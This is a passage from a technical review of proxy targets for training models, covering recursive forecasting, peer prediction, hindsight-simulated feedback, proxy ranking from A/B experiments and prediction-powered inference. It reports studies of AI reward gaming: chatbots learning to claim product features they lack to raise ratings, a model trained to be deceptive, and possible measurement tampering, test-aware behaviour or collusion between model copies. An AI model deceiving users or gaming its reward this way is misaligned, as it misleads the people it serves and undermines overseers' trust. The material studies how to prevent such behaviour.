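When a model is trained to predict its own later forecasts, an error can be added once or at every step. Suppose the true probability of a win is 0.50 throughout, and the model has an upward bias that adds 0.02 each time. In October it forecasts 0.52. In September it correctly predicts the October forecast of 0.52 but adds another 0.02, which makes 0.54. In August it forecasts 0.56, so the error after three steps is 0.06.

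An error caused by missing information, by contrast, stays the same size however long the chain is. If the model lacks information about a change in the voting rules and therefore predicts 0.47 in October, it will also predict 0.47 in September and August, with an error of 0.03 each time.

Arun notes that the growth of a repeated bias depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the model maximises its expected score plus a bonus of cp, where p is its answer and c is the strength of its optimism. If it expects the next answer to be q, the Brier score leads it to answer

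p = q + c/2

so c = 0.04 adds 0.02 at every step. Under the logarithmic score, the best answer satisfies

p = q + cp(1 − p)

and a small probability grows by about 4% of itself at each step. This growth is exponential, but over a short chain it does less harm. Three steps would raise a forecast of 1% to 7% under the Brier score and to about 1.1% under the logarithmic score.

Training on the chain should reduce repeated biases, because each one shows up as a gap between one forecast and the next. If forecasts typically move by ten percentage points in a month, a developer needs about 100 independent questions to tell a two-point bias from chance. The last step is harder to check because it relies on noisy outcomes. The same test would take about 2,500 questions with probabilities near 50%. Any bias that remains in the last forecast passes back to all the earlier ones.

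### When recursive forecasting should work

Arun gives several conditions. Developers need a trustworthy measurement of the final outcome, and they must keep control of the rewards until it arrives. The forecast must have little influence on the event, or the model could earn its reward with a self-fulfilling prediction. The model must also believe that developers will carry out the plan. If it suspects it is only being tested, it may go back to giving answers that look good immediately.

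Recursive forecasting may provide good labels for training a predictor but a poor reward for training a policy. Arun expects the forecasts to become much less reliable if developers train a second model to obtain favourable ones, because that model could learn to interfere with the measurement at the end of the chain.

The method would not help if a model is short-sighted for another reason, such as a habit of pleasing the user. It is also not always needed for questions that take months to resolve, because developers can train on events that have already happened, as Turtel and colleagues did. If a model's knowledge ends in January and it is now December, a developer can immediately train it on real forecasts of up to eleven months. A chain is more useful for longer periods, or for questions about new situations that past events do not resemble.

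### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions have outcomes that nobody can observe, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a mask mandate that the government did not impose. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two teams, and scores each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

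Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all research the question and answer 500 million, but they could also all answer zero without doing any work. In either case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If they all know that at least one of them always does the research, only the researched answer can win, provided that forecasters who do the research reach the same conclusion.

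Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could still coordinate their answers, so organisers need to keep team membership secret.

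Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, using ten questions, all due to resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19, the weather and markets. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, a second that its forecasts would be scored against those of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with outcome scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought possible, outcome scoring was somewhat better, at −0.61 against −0.51 for reciprocal scoring.

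The experiment shows that people will work as hard to predict experts as to predict events. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it does not test whether two groups that predict each other will settle on careful answers, because the superforecasters were competing to predict the actual outcomes. The paper describes the experiment as closer to proxy scoring, the method Witkowski and colleagues tested with crowd averages.

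Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage everyone to give the same answer to every question. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) therefore uses a version that adds points when two people's forecasts match on the same question and deducts points when they match on different questions, so that someone gains nothing by always answering 90%.

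Mandal and colleagues studied 891 online workers who forecast 18 events over a week. Some received payment only for accuracy once the outcomes were known. Others received daily payments based on peer prediction, which scores forecasts against those of other participants, either instead of the accuracy payment or in addition to it. Daily payments led people to update their forecasts more often but did not make the final forecasts measurably more accurate. The four groups' average scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726 (higher is better), with no significant difference. The groups that received daily payments did worse under some methods of combining forecasts.

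Language models can also take part. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, possibly much weaker, model to predict a third model's answer:

score = log P(third answer | first answer) − log P(third answer)

If the weak model gives the third answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the first answer and 0.5 after, the first answer scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The idea is that a truthful and informative answer reveals more about the world, and so makes others' answers easier to predict.

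Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness. The weak model that produced the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they asked a model to judge answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

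Their proofs show that a model cannot gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. The proofs do not cover several models changing their answers together, which is a concern when the participants are copies of one model. Honest participants can also share a mistake, which agreement will not correct. Like a chain of forecasts that never ends in a real outcome, these scores have no fixed connection to the target, so a developer who has even a few real outcomes should include them.

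### Short-term proxies for long-term questions

A real event can provide that connection if it happens soon enough and is related to the distant one. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Tereick considers whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of tasks in 50 years. The talk's example of a short-term proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. AI systems have since reached the gold-medal standard, which answers the short-term question, though the long-term one remains open.

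Tereick judges a proxy by its sensitivity and specificity, two probabilities used in medical testing. Sensitivity is the chance that the short-term event happens if the long-term one will, and specificity is the chance that the short-term event does not happen if the long-term one will not. A perfect proxy has a value of 1 for both. A developer can easily make one of them perfect by accepting a lower value for the other. For example, one could use whether AI will be superhuman within five years as a proxy for whether it will be superhuman in 50. The specificity is 1 if such abilities last, but a "no" would be weak evidence about the following 45 years.

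Forecasters' probabilities let a developer estimate sensitivity and specificity for a one-off event, where neither can be measured. Suppose forecasters give the short-term event S a probability of 0.4, and the long-term event L a probability of 0.5 if S happens and 0.1 if it does not. The overall probability of L is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sensitivity is 0.20/0.26 = 0.77 and specificity is 0.54/0.74 = 0.73. When S resolves, the developer can label the long-term question 0.5 if S happened or 0.1 if it did not, and train on that label. This works like a surrogate index, except that the link between early and late events comes from judgement instead of records.

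Tereick recommends that subject experts write the short-term questions and that skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. Experts know of technical developments that forecasters would not think to ask about, but may be no better at estimating how likely those developments are. The organiser can pay each expert according to how much their question should reduce uncertainty about L. In the example, learning whether S happened would lower the expected logarithmic penalty from 0.57 to 0.47. The organiser can calculate this reduction from the forecasts alone and pay immediately.

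The conditional probabilities are the weak point, since no early event shows whether 0.5 and 0.1 were right. Tereick would use a form of peer prediction to encourage honest answers. The organiser compares each forecaster with two others and finds which of the two gave a forecast for S closer to the forecaster's own. The forecaster loses points if that person's forecast for L given S is not also the closer of the two. The scheme assumes that people who share information will agree on both questions. Tereick presented these as unfinished ideas, without data. The short-term event makes part of the label objective, but the rest still depends on forecasters' views about a future they cannot check.

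### Judging advice after its consequences

Forecasts work well when the target is an event, such as an election result. If the target is whether advice helped someone, the developer can instead ask the person to rate it after acting on it. A rating at the end of a chat reflects only whether the person expects the advice to help, and the chatbot can influence that expectation.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two values of a chat. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given their beliefs when the chat ends. The hindsight value is the expected utility under a prediction of the consequences that does not depend on what the chatbot told the user. In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot's information does not specify the resolution of a $1,010 set. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback says that the set has 8K, and the shopper buys it.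 The foresight value is high because the shopper expects a bargain that meets the requirement. If the set turns out not to have 8K, its true utility is −1.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes when the evaluator gives feedback. The user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model, called the world model, then simulates what happens next, such as the user finding out whether the television has 8K. The evaluator says which of two chats was better only after this simulation. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

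Simulated consequences can be enough if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, because the chatbot's claims then do not affect them. Suppose the simulator is wrong about the required feature 20% of the time, and a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1. Recommending a suitable television then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, and recommending an unsuitable one scores −0.6. The simulator's errors narrow the gap between good and bad advice, but a false claim about a television does not raise its simulated value.

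How far ahead the simulation looks also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the utility difference between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the most that a policy can earn in total is 10. The possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. The result assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, so it gives no protection against a simulator that is wrong about what matters.

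### The marketplace experiments

In the main task, a chatbot helps a shopper choose between three products, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the features, and some are marked as unspecified.

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to act as the chatbot. They used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the shopper, the evaluator and the world model. For each task they collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of chats, keeping 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained models on 1,200 further scenarios. They used two training algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons directly.

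The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Utility, as described at the start, depends on whether the product met the shopper's requirement and how much the shopper overpaid. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings to between −1 and 1. With hindsight, the evaluator learned only whether the product the shopper bought met the requirement.

| Algorithm | Feedback | World model | Satisfaction | True utility |
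|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | – | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | – | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought a product that failed their requirement, since only such purchases count as negative. The chatbots had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, utility rose during training along with satisfaction. Even the small model's own, less accurate simulations made utility positive. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

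They then tested the two kinds of Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Each person chose what to ask, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
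|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical ratings before the outcome, so a company relying on those ratings could not have told which was better, but one more question after the purchase was enough to distinguish them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those earlier ratings had no detectable correlation with utility.

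### What hindsight can miss

People confirmed the study's main result, but the training feedback came from simulated shoppers. Liang and colleagues checked the simulation by asking 30 people in each of ten scenarios which of two stores they preferred. The language model agreed with the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about 5% of the time. The task, shopping for a single required feature, is also one where a language model is likely to react as people do.

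The world model's task was also easy, because it only had to report whether a television had 8K resolution, and the answer was usually in a table. To judge a chatbot's advice to change careers, the simulator would have to predict years of events, and it might make the same errors about the job market as the chatbot. Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator about consequences, but it cannot teach the chatbot facts that the simulator gets wrong.

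A buyer can also be satisfied after bad advice. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three available dishwashers had them, one at $770 and one at $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The shopper bought it and it had the racks, so the outcome did not reveal the $180 overpayment. The researchers also tested a version they call oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator sees all three products and can detect the overpayment. A company can use this method for products, but not for decisions such as choosing a career, because it cannot show customers how a different career would have gone.

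In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the same happens in training, a chatbot that wrongly tells a shopper no product is suitable will not lose points in hindsight, so it could learn to be too discouraging.

Users whom the advice has permanently misled are a harder problem. A patient might take a useless supplement, recover naturally and remain grateful for the recommendation. A chatbot might also persuade a customer that 8K resolution is unimportant, and the customer would then not lower their rating after learning that the television lacks it. The theory behind RLHS treats the user's preferences as fixed, so it does not cover a change like this. In both cases, a developer needs a measurement that does not rely on the user's opinion, such as a medical test or a comparison with people who did not receive the advice.

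Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being, and suggest measuring regret and progress towards goals over days or weeks. They report no data of their own but cite two studies that give some reason to collect such measurements. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily took personal advice from AI assistants, but their well-being did not improve. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattery from models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to help others.

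Anderson and colleagues also explain that companies rarely train on such outcomes because they are sparse, noisy and hard to trace to a particular conversation. A company could still follow up with a random sample of users after a month and compare their answers with the simulated judgements. If the two disagree mainly about one kind of advice, the company could use the real answers for that kind and the simulated judgements for the rest.

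## Ranking candidate proxies on past data

A developer usually finds several possible proxies. The company with the shopping chatbot could train on returns, second ratings, repeat purchases or a weighted combination. If the target has an early value, such as the first week's sales, that is also a candidate, because experts on online experiments found it hard to beat. To choose between the candidates, a developer needs to judge what each one means and also check how it behaved in the past.

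### How people choose when software helps

Software can automatically train and test a model on each candidate proxy, which immediately shows how well the proxy can be predicted but not how relevant it is to the target. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether this imbalance affects which proxy people choose.

The researchers recruited 48 science and engineering students who had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial. Participants imagined working for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, they chose a training outcome for a model to find students with mental health problems. In the other, they chose one for a model to find students whose academic performance was falling. Each task offered ten yes-or-no survey answers, which participants could use alone or join in pairs with "or", giving 55 candidates. For mental health, the answers ranged from "frequently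 feel worried about mental health" to "frequently online grocery shopping". The researchers arranged the options so that the less relevant answers were easier to predict.

The software had four versions, and each student used two. One gave no recommendations and only reported how well a model predicted each candidate the student tried. A second ranked the candidates by predictive performance, and a third ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated from the wording. The fourth put candidates at the top if no other candidate beat them on both measures.

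People who saw no relevance scores chose outcomes that were easier to predict but more than one standard deviation less relevant. Without recommendations, people tended to start with relevant candidates and then drift towards ones that gave better performance. People in all four groups still described their final choice as moderately relevant, so they did not seem to notice the drift.

The study measured relevance with the same scores that two of the versions displayed, which could exaggerate the benefit of displaying them. When the researchers calculated relevance from the students' judgements instead, the pattern held but was weaker, and the difference between no recommendations and the combined ranking was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066). Experts may also be less easily influenced than students. Still, a developer can easily guard against the drift by asking people who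 know the field to rule out irrelevant candidates before anyone sees how well a model predicts them.

### Equally defensible targets

Several candidates may remain after this step. An employer hiring salespeople could predict applicants' annual sales, how well they work with others, or whether customers enjoy dealing with them. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measure how much such a choice matters when an organisation can select only a fixed number of people.

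One method takes the best-fitting model for one target, along with all the models that fit almost as well, and counts the people whom some of these models would select and others would not. The same count can be made across models that predict different reasonable targets, or weighted combinations of them. On the health-cost data that Obermeyer's team released, changing the target could affect who was selected considerably more than switching between near-equal models of a single target.

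Suppose a care programme has one place left and two candidate targets for prediction, emergency costs and flare-ups of chronic illness. Patient A has predicted scores of 0.9 for costs and 0.3 for flare-ups, while patient B has 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B gets the place, with an average of 0.65 against A's 0.60. If costs have a weight of more than 56%, A gets it. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, and more accurate predictions would not show which to use.

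A developer can compare the people selected by models trained on each candidate proxy, as well as the models' accuracy. The choice of proxy matters little if the lists are almost the same, but if they differ, the people responsible for the programme should decide what it is for. Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest share of places that a group could receive under reasonable combinations of the proxies, which shows whether a different target would reduce a disparity.

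### Proxy quality

A developer can use past cases where the target was recorded to compare candidate proxies for training a predictor. If the developer will use the proxy to reward a policy, they also need to know whether changes that raise the proxy raise the target. A company that has run many experiments can check this, because each experiment gives an estimated effect on both.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation, across experiments, between its estimated effect and the true effect on the target. They use the estimated effect for the proxy because that is what a company will have when it makes a decision. The definition leads to the formula

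quality = r / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the target. The variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments is τ², and σ² is the variance of the sampling error in its estimated effect. A good proxy therefore moves with the target and also moves enough to stand out from the noise.

The best proxy can change with the size of the experiment. Suppose clicks have r = 0.4 and a noise ratio σ²/τ² of 0.5, while repeat purchases have r = 0.8 and a noise ratio of 8. Clicks then have a quality of 0.4/√1.5 = 0.33, and repeat purchases 0.8/√9 = 0.27. With 16 times as many users, both noise ratios fall to a sixteenth, and the qualities become 0.39 for clicks and 0.65 for repeat purchases. As with market prices and outcomes, the less noisy measure can be better when data are scarce, even if its r is lower.

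### Combining proxies

A weighted combination can be better than any single proxy. Let c be the list of covariances between each proxy's true effects and the target's, and let V be the covariance matrix of the proxies' estimated effects, including their noise. The best weights w maximise

wᵀc / √(wᵀVw)

with no negative weights and a total of 1. Investors solve the same problem when they choose a portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is expected return divided by volatility. Here the covariance with the target takes the place of return, and the variability of the combined proxy takes the place of risk. A standard solver can minimise xᵀVx subject to cᵀx = 1 and x ≥ 0, and rescaling x to add up to 1 gives the weights.

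Suppose the target's true effects have a variance of 1. Proxy A has a covariance of 0.3 with them and a variance of 1, so its quality is 0.30. Proxy B has a covariance of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5, so its quality is 0.28. If their estimated effects are uncorrelated, the best combination puts 43% of the weight on A and 57% on B, and its quality is 0.41. If the estimated effects have a correlation of 0.9, the best combination is hardly better than A alone, because B adds little new information.

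Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 experiments from an industrial recommendation system, using three metrics picked by experts. They learned the weights on three quarters of the experiments and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, holding out each quarter in turn. In the table, sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the proxy showed a significant effect. The proxy score is the number of experiments where the proxy and the target had significant effects in the same direction, minus the number where they had significant effects in opposite directions, scaled so that 1 is best.

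| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier method of combining | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Even the best quality here is modest. If effects are normally distributed with mean zero, the proxy and the target move in the same direction with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, or about 60% for a quality of 0.302. That figure includes the many experiments with tiny effects, so the proxy should match the target's direction more often when the effect on the proxy is large. The method also assumes that future experiments will resemble past ones.

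When there are dozens of candidates, keeping only the few that appear most predictive can work badly. In simulations by Lal and colleagues where the target depended on five hidden causes, keeping the ten proxies with the largest regression coefficients gave the least accurate estimates of long-term effects. Adding more candidates made those estimates worse, because some looked predictive by chance. Ridge regression, which keeps every proxy but shrinks the weights, was among the most accurate methods. With one hidden cause, the methods hardly differed. New candidates helped most when they measured something the existing ones measured poorly.

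### Sampling error that two metrics share

All these calculations depend on the true effects, but a company observes only estimates. Because it usually measures the proxy and the target on the same people, the errors in the two estimates are related. If the treatment group happens to include more enthusiastic customers, clicks and sales will both look higher even when the treatment does nothing. Across many experiments,

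observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) argue for subtracting the covariance of the sampling errors from the observed covariance. In their clickbait example, customers who click more also buy more, so the sampling errors have a positive covariance, but changes that make a site more like clickbait raise clicks and lower sales. If the true effects have a covariance of −0.5 and the errors one of 0.8, the observed covariance is 0.3, and clicks look like a good proxy for sales even though they are a harmful one.

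Running more experiments of the same size would only give a more precise estimate of 0.3. Larger experiments help, because the error covariance shrinks as the number of people grows. With four times as many people in each experiment, the error covariance would fall to 0.2 and the observed covariance to −0.3.

Bibaut and colleagues propose correcting for the error covariance by estimating it from individual users' data and subtracting it. A company can estimate this covariance very precisely because it has data on millions of users.

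They tested the correction on 96 comparisons at Netflix between a short-term and a long-term metric. With one million users per experiment, the uncorrected slope between the two metrics' effects was about 50% larger than with 15 million users, as expected from shared error. The correction reduced the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%. This figure treats the corrected estimate from the full experiments as the truth, so it shows that the correction brings small-sample estimates closer to the corrected large-sample ones. Netflix uses the method to develop proxies.

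### Why an exact correction can give a worse ranking

A better estimate of each covariance does not always put the candidates in a better order. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, illustrates this with two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

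A is the better proxy, and it ranks first with or without the correction if the observed covariances are exact. In practice, a company estimates them from a limited number of experiments. Subtracting the error covariance barely changes the estimate's uncertainty but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2.

Suppose the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.4. Without the correction, the gap is two standard errors, and the company ranks A first about 98% of the time. With the correction, the gap is half a standard error, and the company ranks A first only 69% of the time. To get back to 98%, the company would need a standard error of 0.1, which would take sixteen times as many experiments because standard errors fall with the square root of the number of experiments.

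The example works because the better proxy also has the larger error covariance. This is plausible when metrics that correlate with profit across customers also tend to move with profit in experiments, but clickbait is an exception.

Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, tested whether the pattern holds in an archive of 262 experiments from one consumer platform. The target was profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it. The 69 candidate proxies were 14 single metrics and 55 combinations of them. The estimated effects on profit were extremely noisy, with only about 10% of their variation reflecting real differences between experiments.

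Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves, then compared the proxy's effect in one half with the profit effect in the other. Different customers have independent sampling errors, so Provenzano did not have to subtract any shared error to measure agreement. The candidates that agreed best with profit also tended to have sampling errors that correlated most strongly with profit's (rank correlation 0.65, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.80).

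That interval is too narrow because many candidates are combinations of the same metrics. Among the 14 single metrics, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. The evidence that shared error helps identify good proxies on this platform is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Provenzano also compared ranking methods in simulations based on the archive, where the correct order of the proxies is known, and on real experiments that the methods had not used. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the proxies and the average profit effect of the changes the company would have launched based on each proxy.

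| Ranking method | Simulated pairs in the right order | The same, without shared error | Result on unused experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the proxy's own noise | 85% | 81% | 0.286 |
| No correction | 82% | 60% | 0.249 |
| Removes shared error (Netflix slope) | 73% | 72% | 0.211 |
| Removes shared error and rescales | 64% | 63% | 0.124 |
| Uses the shared error alone | 79% | – | 0.305 |

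The simulation gave each correction the exact error covariances, so poor estimates of them cannot explain the losses. When Provenzano removed shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method became the worst of the four that remained, which supports the idea that its advantage came from the information in the shared error.

On real experiments, no method differed from the uncorrected one by a statistically significant amount. A few experiments also dominate the results, so for a typical candidate the archive is only about as informative as ten equally influential experiments. The main evidence is that the order of the methods on real experiments closely matched their order in the simulation.

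It is also hard to tell which of the first two methods is better. Correcting only the proxy's noise ordered more pairs correctly, but the uncorrected method found 67% of the true top five candidates, compared with 52% with the correction. A company that needs a short list may care more about finding the top candidates.

### When to remove the shared error

The two papers mostly address different questions. A company needs unbiased covariances to estimate how large an effect to expect or how much weight to give each metric in a combination, so Bibaut and colleagues are right to correct them. But if the company only needs to pick a proxy from a list, it can tolerate bias that doesn't change the ranking.

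Even for ranking, the correction becomes worthwhile with enough good data. In Provenzano's main simulation, when only 10% of the variation in the target's estimated effects was real, the Netflix slope did not overtake the uncorrected method even with 1,000 experiments. It was ahead with 262 experiments when 60% of the variation was real, and with 50 when 95% was. These points differed in a second version of the simulation, so they can't serve as thresholds for other companies. Bibaut and colleagues tested their method in simulations where, by Provenzano's calculation, at least 97% of the variation was real, which helps explain why the correction performed so well there.

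The correction is also right for ranking if shared error favours bad proxies, as with clickbait. A company can check whether it does by repeating the split-customer test on its own experiments. If the candidates with the most shared error also agree best with the target, and the target is noisy, the company should leave the shared error in or correct only the proxy's own noise. If there is no such relationship, or a negative one, keeping the shared error has no advantage, though a small archive of experiments may still be too noisy for a strong correction.

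### Scoring the winner on other experiments

The top-ranked candidate usually looks better than it is. Suppose ten proxies are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average, because the top proxy is the one whose score was raised most by chance. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this "winner's curse" affects companies that use the same data to choose a decision rule and to evaluate it, even if they choose the rule by its effect on a proxy. The paper recommends cross-validation, which means choosing a rule on part of the data, scoring it on the rest, and repeating this with a different part held out each time.

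Using the same customers to decide on launches and to measure their profit can inflate the score through shared error, even if the experiments are new. A lucky sample that makes a proxy look good enough to justify a launch will also make the launch look profitable. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the uncorrected method's result rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

A developer with 120 past experiments could therefore rank the candidates on 90 of them and score the leading ones on the other 30, then repeat this with different splits until every experiment has been used once for scoring. In each scoring experiment, the developer would use half the customers to check whether the proxy favours a launch and the other half to measure the launch's effect on the target. If the model is meant for a new product area, the developer should hold out whole areas instead of random experiments. The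 relative order of Provenzano's ranking methods changed when the ranking came from one area and the scores from another.

The developer should then estimate the difference in quality between the leading candidates, with a margin of error. In the results of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the best combination of metrics had a quality of 0.302 and the best single metric 0.258. If a developer found the same gap of 0.044 with a margin of error of 0.05, the data would not show which was better. The single metric would then be the sensible choice, provided it was equally relevant, because it has no weights to get wrong and people can more easily notice when it stops measuring what it used to. The top-ranked proxy may still not be good enough to train on, so the developer should check it separately against the target.

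## Validating a proxy against observed outcomes

Darmon and colleagues compare a proxy with trusted measurements of the target at four levels. They ask whether the labelled cases represent the population, whether proxy and outcome agree case by case, whether both lead to the same overall conclusion, and whether the relationship holds in new domains, such as another country or a new experiment. The order of the levels matters because a correction at one level can mislead if an earlier level has failed. Their open-source package, proxymate, offers 46 checks and suggests a correction for most kinds of failure.

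### Labelled cases that represent the population

Validation data often consist of cases that someone had a reason to examine. Suppose the company with the shopping chatbot wants to know how often the advice is bad. Auditors have checked 1,000 chats, but software had flagged 900 of these as suspicious, and it flags only 10% of all chats. If the advice is bad in 40% of flagged chats and 2% of the others, the rate in the audited sample is 36%, while the true rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%.

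The main statistic at this level is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between a feature's average in the labelled cases and its average in the population, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Darmon and colleagues treat a value below 0.1 as negligible. If the value is larger, the developer can weight each labelled case by the share of such cases in the population divided by their share in the sample. In the example, each flagged chat gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and every other chat a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

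Weighting corrects the estimate to 5.8% on average, but 100 chats now carry 90% of the weight. The effective sample size shows how much precision this costs:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 123, so the 1,000 audits provide about as much information as 123 chats chosen at random. When this number is very low, weighting cannot fix the sample. The company can then audit more unflagged chats or limit its conclusions to the kinds of chat it has covered well.

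Weighting also assumes that audited chats resemble unaudited chats of the same kind. If the auditors picked the 100 unflagged chats for looking odd, weighting would magnify the bias from that choice.

### Agreement case by case

At the next level, the developer compares the proxy with the outcome in individual cases, where the average difference measures bias. The developer also checks how well the proxy is calibrated and how well it ranks cases. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that the proxy scores a randomly chosen bad chat above a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

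A developer can correct a constant bias by subtracting it, and poor calibration by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression allows any rising curve but needs more labels. Ji and colleagues point out that a proxy may also need separate corrections for different groups. For example, a model that diagnoses patients from scans alone cannot use their age, so its scores may need a separate correction for each age group.

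Applying a rising curve to the proxy's scores cannot fix poor ranking. If the proxy gives a bad chat 0.3 and a good chat 0.4 when the bad chat should score higher, any such curve will leave them in the wrong order. The developer has to find another proxy or build a better one.

The developer should repeat these checks for each important group of cases, because opposite biases in two groups can cancel out in the overall figures.

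### Prediction-powered inference

Small errors in individual cases can cancel out or add up, so the third level compares overall results. The developer estimates an average or a treatment effect from the proxy, then again from the outcome. The proxy fails if the confidence interval for the proxy-based estimate often excludes the outcome-based estimate, or if the two treatment effects have opposite signs.

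*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suggested correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose that software estimates the probability of bad advice in each of 10,000 unaudited chats, and that these estimates average 0.12. Auditors have checked another 500 chats, chosen at random, and the software's average estimate for those is 0.03 higher than the rate of bad advice the auditors found. PPI subtracts this error, so the corrected estimate is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09.

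The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_p²/N)

where n is the 500 labelled chats and N the 10,000 unlabelled ones. The standard deviation of the proxy is σ_p, and σ_d is that of the difference between proxy and outcome. If σ_p is 0.25 and σ_d is 0.20, the interval runs from 0.072 to 0.108. To get the same precision from audits alone, the company would need about 950 of them. The software's scores on their own would give a much narrower interval, from 0.115 to 0.125, but around the wrong value.

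The same idea can correct a training objective. Ji and colleagues describe a version in which the developer calculates the average loss on the proxy over the unlabelled cases, then adds the average difference between the loss on the outcome and the loss on the proxy over the labelled cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid for averages and for the coefficients of linear and logistic regression, however bad the proxy is.

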